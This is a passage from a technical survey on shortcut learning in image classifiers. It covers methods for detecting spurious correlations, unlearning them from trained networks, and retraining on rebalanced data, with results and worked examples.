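3. Average the vectors in a cluster, subtract the average for its most common class, and choose the phrase whose vector best matches the difference.

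The second step scores how well an image with vector z, label y and prediction ŷ fits cluster j by

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The higher the exponent γ, the more the clustering favours uniform errors over similar-looking images. The subtraction in the third step removes what is typical of the class, so that a cluster of misclassified waterbirds on land is not described only as "bird".

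To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they knew of at least one subset on which the model did badly because the subset was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or went against a correlation in the training data. Only the last of these reasons involves a shortcut. Domino identified the known subset in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

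Some of these models were real networks, which may have had other, unlabelled weaknesses. A method would get no credit for finding one, so the researchers also simulated models whose remaining errors were random. Their main measure was the share of the ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to the known subset. Ten correct examples may be enough for a person to recognise a shortcut, but the measure does not show how much of the subset the method found.

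When the subset to be found consisted of photographs that went against a correlation, a much simpler baseline did better than Domino. The baseline sorted the data by label and prediction, for example putting all waterbirds that the model classified as landbirds together. This probably works because a shortcut tends to cause one kind of mistake in each group that goes against the correlation. Domino had a larger advantage on rare and mislabelled subsets, where it roughly doubled the score of the next-best method.

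However, the baseline does not name what it finds. For photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 41.0% of the correlation cases, and in the top ten in 55.4%. For rare subsets, the figures were 34.7% and 57.4%.

Kim and colleagues' method, Bias-to-Text, writes the descriptions first. Like BEE, it uses a captioning model and a keyword extractor, but it applies them only to the misclassified images of one class. Each word a then gets the score

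s(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified images − average similarity of a to the correctly classified images,

where CLIP supplies the similarities. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both sets of images equally well. The keywords name what the conflicting examples contain, so "forest" here indicates that the model expects waterbirds to be on water.

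Bias-to-Text recovered the known spurious attributes of both Waterbirds and CelebA. All five captioning models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "forest" for waterbirds, "beach" for landbirds and "man" for blond hair, though only one produced "lake". For CelebA, "man" scored 1.06, just above the 1.0 cut-off for using a keyword to label images. Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to guess each image's group, and found them more accurate than Domino or the errors used by Just Train Twice. But two datasets with well-known shortcuts are a much easier test than Domino's 1,235 cases, and they do not show how often the method would succeed on unfamiliar data.

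Captions can also leave out the relevant detail. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds a visual explanation before the captioning step so that the captions focus on the parts of the image that influenced the classifier. Both versions still depend on the captions, as BEE does. Kim and colleagues expect captions to be poor for medical and satellite images.

A high-scoring keyword does not establish a shortcut. Kim and colleagues count any attribute that often accompanies errors as a bias. This includes snow added to a photograph, which may just make the object harder to see. They also found that an ImageNet classifier often failed on wardrobes in pictures from low-income countries, and "cave" was a keyword for these errors. The classifier may associate wardrobes with bright bedrooms, or it may never have seen wardrobes of that kind. Separating the two explanations would require showing it the same wardrobe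 in both settings.

### Removing an object and counting changed predictions

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) makes such comparisons on a large scale. Its method, SPIRE, uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with an outline drawn around each object. For a pair such as tennis racket and person, SPIRE sorts the photographs into four sets: those with both, only a racket, only a person, and neither. It can move a photograph from one set to another by covering an object with a grey box or by pasting in a new object.

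SPIRE detects shortcuts by hiding the people in photographs that show both a person and a racket, then counting how often the model changes its answer about the racket. A ResNet-18 changed its answer 63% of the time, although the racket was still there. The same model detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without them. In one example, an attribution map made the person seem irrelevant, yet the model missed the racket once the person was hidden.

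Plumb and colleagues repeated the count for about 2,700 pairs of objects, all those with at least 25 training photographs containing both. In 29 pairs, removing the second object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. Five of them were:

| Object to detect | Object removed | Removed object's frequency in all photographs | Its frequency alongside the object to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
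| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

The tie and the cat form a negative pattern: the model treats a cat as evidence that there is no tie. The link between toothbrushes and people is more surprising, because people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, so a list of correlations between objects would not have included it. The model may be responding to a face close to the camera, which the label "person" does not distinguish from a distant pedestrian.

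A strong correlation does not always produce a shortcut. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues built training sets for 13 pairs of objects, controlling how often the two objects in each pair appeared together. For five pairs, the model lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the objects almost always appeared together in training.

The counts support a causal claim because the two versions of a photograph differ only in the edit, so if the answer changes, hiding the person must have changed it. The gap between 86.6% and 41.2% could come partly from other differences between photographs with and without people. A racket that nobody is holding may be lying on a shelf, partly hidden or small in the picture.

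The edit itself can change the prediction, though. A grey box is unlike anything in the training data, and Nauta and colleagues had shown with skin-lesion classifiers how much an unfamiliar object can disturb a prediction. Plumb and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often hiding an object changed predictions in general. The mean was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, far below the 40% threshold. The check is useful but incomplete, because people in tennis photographs often fill much of the frame and stand right next to the racket, so the boxes that hide them may be more disruptive than average. A stricter control would place boxes of the same size over other parts of the same photographs.

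Plumb and colleagues also compared accuracy on unedited photographs with and without the second object. For the 29 pairs, the accuracy gaps were generally in the direction expected from the correlation. This comparison and the edits have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more credible that the shortcuts are real.

People still have to judge whether each pattern is a fault. In another experiment, removing the aeroplanes from photographs of runways changed the model's answer 50.7% of the time. Plumb and colleagues treated this pattern as spurious, but an aeroplane is reasonable evidence that a strip of tarmac is a runway. The method also needs an object that someone can outline and remove.

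### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

A simple edit can't remove a patient's age from an X-ray, and age may legitimately help with a diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the model instead of the image. The paper counts an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Unlike a test of whether an attribute is irrelevant to the task, this criterion allows for attributes that are partly relevant.

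The test, called ShorT, works as follows:

1. Give the network two heads, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts age. Both use the same representation.
2. Multiply the age head's influence on the representation by a chosen factor during training. A positive factor makes the representation carry more information about age, and a negative one makes it carry less.
3. Train models with 25 different factors and five random starts each, 125 in all.
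4. Freeze each representation and train a linear model to predict age from it. A smaller average error means that the representation encodes age more strongly.
5. Check whether fairness changes systematically with that error across the models.

To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues fitted curves for how the true and false positive rates change with age, then averaged the absolute values of the slopes. An average of s means that performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age, so 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade. Zero means no steady trend with age.

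They applied the test to chest X-rays labelled for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than the others. By dropping selected images, the researchers also made a biased dataset with a gap of 11.2 years and a balanced one with approximately matched ages. A negative correlation in this table means that models encoding age more strongly were less fair:

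| Training data | Rank correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne, original | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the planted bias, which is good evidence that the test works as intended. They also show that how much a model encodes about age is a poor guide to its fairness, which depends on whether the training data was biased. Among models that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

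The acne result comes from a model that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average, and the model encoded age and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. But Brown and colleagues found that this gap in sensitivity did not depend significantly on how strongly the model encoded age, and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include acne looking different in older people or the training set containing too few older patients with acne.

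That conclusion is less secure than the one about the biased X-rays. The correlations for acne and for the original effusion data are close, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values also depend on how many models the researchers chose to train. Brown and colleagues say the test detects a shortcut without measuring its strength, so a borderline result is hard to interpret.

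They also tested race in a model that detects an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.469, positive here because a higher score meant stronger encoding), and some models were fairer than the original without performing worse. The test requires the attribute's value for every patient and enough patients at each value to measure fairness. It also requires training many new models, so its result applies to the training set-up and not to one finished network.

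In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 shortcut detectors on artificial representations. Most of the detectors look for information about an attribute such as sex. Three of the 12 reported a shortcut in every test that had none. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but agreement among such detectors mainly shows that the attribute is encoded, rather than that a model uses it.

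### Traces of the camera

The grass, the patch and the tennis player are all visible, but *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied attributes that people usually cannot see, such as the camera's make, its aperture and the JPEG compression settings. These attributes leave faint patterns in the pixels and correlate with what the picture shows. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

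To test whether such correlations make networks rely on the traces, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the training set. This edit is more realistic than a grey box because websites and phones routinely recompress photographs.

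They measured reliance with a simple classifier that labels a test image by the training images whose representations are most similar. In one run, images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other run, they reversed this. A network that ignored compression would score the same both times. The difference between the two scores grew as the correlation between class and compression in training became stronger. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images and rose on test images with the same correlation.

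A network trained with the JPEG correlation also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, which suggests that it learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. Results on LAION with real camera settings were consistent with this. Of three training sets of 6.4 million images each, the one with the strongest correlations produced the most sensitive networks.

The effect is smaller with ordinary training data. For a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, the two runs differed by 2.7 percentage points. Varying colour and blur during training reduced the difference to 1.4 points, and adding a layer trained to hide the JPEG setting reduced it to 0.8. With both, the difference fell to 0.3 points and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. Each measure also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the type of camera, although the added layer was trained only on JPEG settings.

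A captioning model is unlikely to mention JPEG compression, and a person looking through clusters of images would probably miss it. Stojnić and colleagues could test for it because they already suspected it and could control the compression themselves. They also found that networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling computer-generated images from photographs, a task where faint pixel patterns such as compression traces are useful evidence.

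## What it means to unlearn a shortcut

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of what it learned no longer affects it. Much of the early work was about privacy. European data protection law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a photograph from the training set does not change a network that has already learned from it. Privacy methods start from a list of examples to delete. A shortcut comes with no such list, because it usually comes from how often an attribute and a label occur together. For example, any single image of a waterbird over water in the Waterbirds training set would be harmless on its own.

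### Four targets

*Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between unlearning individual examples, a whole class, and a feature such as colour or gender. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) describes another target, the association between a label and a spurious attribute. Unlearning this association disables the shortcut but preserves the model's ability to predict the label. Each target has its own standard of success and its own reference model, the ideal that the unlearned model should match.

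| Target | Success | Reference model | On Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The model behaves as if it had never trained on them | Retrained on the remaining examples | Delete chosen photographs |
| A class | The model no longer recognises the class but still recognises the others | Retrained without the class | Delete all waterbirds |
| A feature | The model behaves as if the feature had never been in its training data | Retrained on data with the feature erased or replaced | Erase every background |
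| An association | The attribute no longer affects the predicted label | Balanced retraining, with every group equally frequent | Keep the backgrounds but break their link with the birds |

Deleting the waterbird class makes no sense here, since it would leave only one kind of bird to predict. The other three targets are possible, and they differ in whether the model may still recognise water. If the target is the feature, the model should be as if it had learned nothing about backgrounds from these photographs. Removing only the association allows the model to recognise water, as long as water does not change its prediction of the bird class. A linear head meets this condition if its weights have no component along the background direction.

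Lu and Ji therefore do not require a model to erase the attribute. Their reference model starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so it can probably recognise water too.

For most shortcuts, it is better to remove the learned association between the attribute and the label than to erase the attribute from the representation, because the harm comes from wrong predictions, such as misclassifying a bird because of its background. Erasing the attribute can also damage a core feature that the network represents in a similar way, as with skin tone and lesion colour. The main argument for erasing it is that a new head trained on the same representation could otherwise learn to rely on the attribute again.

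### Retraining as a reference for deletion

Researchers call the examples to be deleted the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining from scratch on the retain set as the gold standard. The deleted examples cannot influence the new weights, because training never used them.

Retraining on the retain set does not guarantee that the new model avoids the shortcut. If the shortcut still predicts the labels in that set, even a perfectly retrained model learns it again. Deleting a random tenth of Waterbirds leaves about 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. Deleting the 240 photographs of birds on the other background would make the problem worse, because the background would then match the bird in every remaining training photograph.

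Deletion can remove the correlation. Based on the group counts, this takes at least 1,054 deletions, all of them waterbirds on water. That would leave 3 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so about 5% of each kind of bird would appear on water. The background would then carry no information about the label, but the network would have only 59 waterbirds to learn from.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) summarises two more general objections to judging unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching the retrained weights does not prove that a model has unlearned anything. Retraining with different settings can also produce a different model, so a model may have unlearned successfully without matching one particular retrained model.

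"Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" argues that what counts as successful unlearning depends on the purpose. For privacy, the error on the forget set should match that of a model retrained without those examples, because an unusually high error can reveal that someone asked for them to be deleted. For removing a bias, the paper favours the highest possible error on the forget set, on the grounds that its labels reflect unwanted behaviour. That standard does not fit Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background. If the forget set held waterbirds on water, the model would have to call them all landbirds, although their labels are correct.

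### Four methods for approximate deletion

Retraining a large network for every request is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that change the existing weights instead. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on shortcuts:

- NegGrad+ continues training on both sets but reverses the updates for the forget set, which raises the loss there.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to stay close to the original's predictions on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.
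- SalUn uses gradients to select the weights most relevant to the forget set, and restricts another unlearning method, such as training on random labels, to those weights.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set.

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) introduced SSD. For each weight i, the method computes an importance F_i, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) sets out the rule, SSD shrinks the weight if

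F_i(forget set) / F_i(retain set) ≥ λ,

where λ is a threshold that the user chooses.

These methods can work well when a few bad examples cause the problem. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 training images from each of two classes, trained a ResNet on a small dataset that included them, and put the mislabelled images in the forget set. The original model's error score on the two classes was 56.0, compared with 24.0 for a model retrained without the bad images. SCRUB reached 19.0, NegGrad+ 47.5, and ordinary further training on the retain set 52.0.

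A shortcut that appears throughout the dataset is harder to unlearn, because all four methods try to preserve what the model does on the retain set. If the original model relies on the background there, SCRUB trains its copy to keep doing so. SSD has a similar problem if the forget set is a random sample. The weights that detect water then matter about equally to both sets, so the ratio stays near 1 and SSD leaves them unchanged unless λ is very low.

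The size of the forget set matters too. Fan and colleagues tested five earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that results for forgetting 10% of the data did not necessarily hold at 50%. Experiments typically delete no more than 5–10% of the data, according to the SSD paper, but removing the correlation from Waterbirds requires deleting at least 22%.

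Lu and Ji adapt all four methods to unlearn associations by replacing the forget set with a training objective that makes the attribute harder to predict within each class.

### Unlearning a feature

In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) keep every example and correct only the affected parts. Suppose a credit-scoring model has learned from applicants' gender. They would replace each affected example z with a copy z̃ that has the same label but a neutral value for gender. Retraining on the corrected data produces the reference model.

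To remove a feature altogether, one sets its value to zero in every example. If a model starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, this has the same effect as deleting the feature's column from the data, because a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the sum.

The method then estimates the retrained weights without retraining. Its simplest form is

new weights = old weights − τ × [sum of gradients on the corrected examples − sum of gradients on the original examples],

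where τ sets the size of the step. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss. The update therefore lowers the loss on the corrected examples and raises it on the originals. What the two versions have in common largely cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the changed feature. A more accurate form also uses second derivatives and needs no τ.

Warnecke and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected model can be from a retrained one, but the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Models such as logistic regression meet this condition, but deep networks do not. The bound also grows with the number of corrected examples. This is a problem for shortcuts because every Waterbirds photograph has a background, so all of them may need correcting.

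Images raise another difficulty because a feature such as the background has no fixed set of pixels, whereas gender occupies one column of a table. Xu and colleagues say that the method of Warnecke and colleagues mainly suits tabular data. For images, Xu and colleagues train a second network to mask the unwanted feature, then fine-tune the original model on the masked images.

Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier on skin-lesion photographs with the coloured patches erased, which makes it a reference model for unlearning that feature. Its sensitivity still fell sharply when they pasted patches into the test images. A model that behaves as if it had never seen a feature can therefore react strongly when the feature appears. If a clinic's photographs will still contain patches, it would be better to train on images where patches appear equally often with both diagnoses.

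Warnecke and colleagues designed their method to unlearn features, but it can also target the association between a feature and a label, because it allows a different replacement value for each example. Replacing every Waterbirds background with one drawn at random, regardless of the bird, would keep water and land in the data but remove their correlation with the label.

### When retraining has to learn something new

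Unlearning a shortcut can require a network to learn a new feature as well as lose the shortcut. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a dataset on which a network trained on all the data learns only a shortcut, while a network retrained after a small part of the data is deleted mostly uses a core feature that the original network never learned.

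Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and three input numbers. One is the shortcut s = cy, where c sets its strength, so s always reveals the label. The other two come from a pair z₁, z₂, each 1 or −1 at random, and the core feature is their product z₁z₂. The product depends on whether z₁ and z₂ are equal, so neither is informative alone, as in the XOR problem.

A fraction ε of the data forms the forget set. In the retain set the product equals the label, and in the forget set it equals the opposite of the label. Dolgova and colleagues also scale the pair so that the product is small in the retain set and large in the forget set. For ε = 0.05, the numbers are:

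| Part of the data | Share | Scaled product × label | Share × signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.0475 |
| Forget set | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.0475 |

The signals add up to zero for any ε below one half. The core feature is useless on average over the full dataset, so training strengthens only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set leaves the positive signal, which makes the core feature useful.

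The shortcut still predicts every remaining label perfectly, so it may seem odd that retraining moves away from it. The reason lies in how the two features grow. The network's score is

f = a·s + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)²,

where z̃ is the scaled pair, a is the weight on the shortcut, and u and v are weights that together can represent the product. The weights u and v start out equal, with a small size δ, so their terms cancel. During retraining, the push on a does not depend on how large a already is, while the push on u and v is proportional to their own size. If G measures how far retraining has progressed, the shortcut's strength grows like G² and the core feature's like e^(4G). (Strength here means how much of the variation in the representation a feature accounts for.) In the limit of endless training, the ratio of shortcut to core strength falls to zero.

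Retraining never removes the shortcut, because the shortcut's weight keeps growing too. It only makes the shortcut small relative to the core feature, and this can take a very long time. In a rough calculation with the paper's formulas, taking c = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the original network reaches 99% confidence after about 100 units of training time. After retraining for the same length of time, the shortcut is still roughly 1,000 times as strong as the core feature, and the core feature overtakes it only after about 10³⁰ units. With a weaker shortcut, c = 0.5, this takes about 500,000 units. The theorem correctly describes the limit that retraining approaches, but a strong shortcut could keep the network from getting close to that limit in practice.

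### Why random relabelling and gradient ascent fall short

Random relabelling starts from the original network and trains it on the forget set with labels chosen by coin toss. The best score for random labels is zero. In the forget set, the shortcut pushes the score towards the true label and the core feature pushes it the other way, so the score reaches zero when the two cancel out. Training then stops changing the network, although the shortcut is still there.

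The final ratio follows in three steps. Write q for the size of the core term before scaling:

1. On the forget set, the shortcut contributes ac and the core feature (1 − ε)q, so training stops at ac = (1 − ε)q.
2. The strength of the shortcut is (ac)², and that of the core feature is 2ε(1 − ε)q².
3. Dividing one by the other gives (1 − ε)²q² / [2ε(1 − ε)q²] = (1 − ε)/(2ε).

For ε = 0.05 this is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and for ε = 0.01 it is 0.99/0.02 = 49.5. The shortcut dominates more as the deletion gets smaller. Dolgova and colleagues prove that simultaneously training on the correct labels of the retain set leads to the same limit.

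They contrast these ratios with the zero that retraining approaches, but that comparison assumes unlimited training time. In the rough calculation above, random relabelling would soon bring the ratio close to 9.5, while retraining for 100 units would leave it at about 1,000, so random relabelling would have moved further towards the core feature.

Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. It eventually matches the retrained network's balance of features, but slowly. The original network classifies the forget set correctly and with high confidence, and the gradient of the loss is tiny for such answers. Most of the time therefore goes to undoing that confidence, which took about as long to build in the original training.

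Dolgova and colleagues prove that, as training time grows, the time needed for gradient ascent can get arbitrarily close to the time needed for retraining if the shortcut is strong enough or the initial core weights are small enough. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 1, their formula for the limit gives about 31% of the retraining time for c = 1 and 83% for c = 3. An approximate method is supposed to save most of the retraining time, but gradient ascent saves only about 17% when c = 3.

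### Experiments with eight methods

To see whether real networks show similar gaps, Dolgova and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs in 20 broader groups. They deleted one class from each group, 20% of the training data, and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining.

They measured how many of the retrained networks' features were missing from the unlearned ones. For each feature that recurred across 20 retrained networks, they looked for the most similar pattern of responses in 20 unlearned networks, giving stronger features more weight. A score of zero means nothing was missing. They also froze each representation and trained a new linear head on it to classify the flower photographs in the Flowers-102 dataset.

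| Model | Accuracy on deleted classes (%) | Missing features, measured on flowers | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.3 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
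| AMUN | 2.1 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.4 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Seven of the eight methods brought accuracy on the deleted classes close to zero, as retraining does, but their accuracy on flowers was 5 to 15 points lower than with retraining. Testing only the deleted classes would not have shown this difference.

The flower test alone does not measure unlearning, though. On that test, influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of the deleted examples and adjusts the weights to remove it, did almost as well as retraining, but the resulting network still recognised every deleted image. The original network, which had unlearned nothing, scored 89.71%. All these networks started from one trained on a much larger image collection, so the low scores probably reflect damage to general visual features that retraining preserved.

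An intervention by Dolgova and colleagues supports the view that the missing features matter. For the features that SalUn's networks lacked, they copied the responses from retrained networks and added them to the representation. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flower and pet datasets, while adding random responses did not. The procedure needs a retrained network to copy from, so it can help diagnose a problem but cannot replace retraining.

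Two models that make the same predictions can also stop agreeing when training continues. Suppose they produce the same outputs from different representations, and we update both heads on one example. How much the output for any other image changes depends on the inner product of its representation with that of the example. If this inner product differs between the two models, their outputs diverge after a single step.

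In one experiment, researchers trained new heads on the retain set plus half of the forget set. Representation unlearning had been closest to retraining on the usual accuracy measures, but in this test it showed one of the largest gaps from retraining.

### How far this applies to real shortcuts

The main experiment tested class unlearning by deleting whole classes from CIFAR-100, so it gives little direct evidence about shortcuts. In a smaller, more relevant test, Dolgova and colleagues took 20 classes of sea animals, fish, trees and flowers, and deleted the animal and fish images with a blue border region and the plant images with a green one. These images made up 4.64% of the training data. With a ResNet-56, the unlearned and retrained features again differed greatly. But the researchers compared only features and the behaviour of new heads. They did not report accuracy on fish without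 blue water, so the test does not show whether retraining reduced reliance on colour.

The toy network shows that deleting a small amount of data can change which feature a network relies on. But the result depends on an unusual forget set, whose core feature predicts the wrong label and exactly cancels the signal in the rest of the data. The closest real equivalent would be a small set of mislabelled or misleading images. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the birds match their labels, and the background is also a very good predictor.

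Real networks also tend to learn something about the core feature even when a shortcut is available, as Le and colleagues' ResNet-18 did on Waterbirds. If the representation already separates waterbirds from landbirds well, a new head that ignores the background may be enough. Otherwise, suppressing the background leaves the head with few useful features, and the network needs further training on examples that show what a waterbird looks like.

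## Retraining on rebalanced or filtered data

One way to remove a shortcut is to retrain the network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Researchers either reweight groups of examples or change which examples are used for training.

### Balancing the groups

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so large groups dominate. Balanced retraining minimises the average over groups instead. With m groups, the objective is

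(1/m) × [average loss in group 1 + … + average loss in group m].

Reweighting gives every group the same total weight by multiplying each example's loss by n/(m × n_g), where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of groups, and n_g is the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, the multiplier is 4,795/(4 × 56) = 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 4,795/(4 × 3,498) = 0.34 for a landbird on land. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. Both methods need a group label for every training image, and usually for the validation images held back from training to choose settings.

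Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling and reweighting matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune, even though subsampling can discard 95% of the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for a simple case. It proves that subsampling can reduce the worst-group error of a support vector machine when extreme values are common in the data. This classifier's boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, and a large group probably contains more extreme examples than a small one, which would give the large group more influence.

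### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the weights: the largest of [average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group m].

Suppose one network has group losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.4 in every group. The first is better under balanced retraining, which minimizes the mean group loss (0.3 versus 0.4), while the second is better under Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss (0.4 versus 0.9). Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example.

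The objective has little effect on a network that memorises its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to prevent memorisation: a strong penalty on large weights, and stopping training early. Worst-group test accuracies were:

| Setting | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
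|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

These restrictions make standard training worse, because a network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the smallest group poorly. Under Group DRO, the same restrictions force the network to learn a rule that works for all groups.

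Small groups can still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 1.0 for the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This adds about eight times as much to the smallest group's loss as to the largest group's, so training gives more weight to the smallest group.

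### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids labelling groups in the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two stages:

1. Train a first network in the standard way, stopping before it memorises the exceptions, and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, counting each listed example λ times.

The second network minimises

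λ × [sum of losses on the listed examples] + [sum of losses on all other examples].

Averaged over four datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO.

JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose λ and the stopping point, and Liu and colleagues found these labels essential. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. So somebody must identify the shortcut before using JTT, even though the training data needs no group labels.

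The method is also limited by the accuracy of the error list. If only 35% of the listed examples are conflicting, as in the earlier Waterbirds calculation, even a very large λ cannot raise their share of the training weight above 35%, whereas balanced retraining gives conflicting examples 50%.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), makes use of this. It trains a network on all the data in the standard way, keeps the representation, and fits a new classifier head on a smaller dataset with equally large groups. If f(x) is the fixed representation of image x, the second stage minimises

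average loss of (w · f(x) + b) over the balanced dataset,

where only the head's weights w and constant b can change. The first stage needs no group labels, so only the images in the balanced dataset need them. Fitting a linear head is also much cheaper than training a network.

DFR can use only what the representation contains, and it does not remove the shortcut information from it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new head on selected features from all layers instead, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

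### Fast Model Debiasing and influence estimates

Balancing treats all examples in a group alike. Influence estimates can help find the individual examples responsible for a shortcut, because they predict how the trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these estimates in a method called Fast Model Debiasing (FMD).

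FMD first measures the bias with counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in two colours. The bias B is the average absolute difference in the model's predicted probability across the pairs. The influence of a training example z on B is

I(z) = −∇B · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving z slightly more weight in training moves the model's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and ∇B converts that movement into a change in bias. If I(z) is positive, extra weight on z increases the bias, so deleting z should reduce it.

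For example, take a logistic regression with one weight for the bird and one for the background, both equal to 0.69. The bird input is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background input is 1 for water and −1 for land. For simplicity, let H be the identity matrix, and let the bias depend only on the background weight, so ∇B = (0, 1).

| Training example | ∇L(z) | I(z) |
|---|---|---|
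| Waterbird on water | (−0.2, −0.2) | +0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | (−0.5, +0.5) | −0.5 |

The aligned example strengthens the bias, and the conflicting one counteracts it. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked real training images of coloured digits.

To delete an example approximately, one adds H⁻¹∇L(z) to the model's weights. For the waterbird on water, this lowers both weights by 0.2, so it weakens the core feature along with the shortcut. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. For an aligned example c and its conflicting counterpart c̄, FMD uses the update

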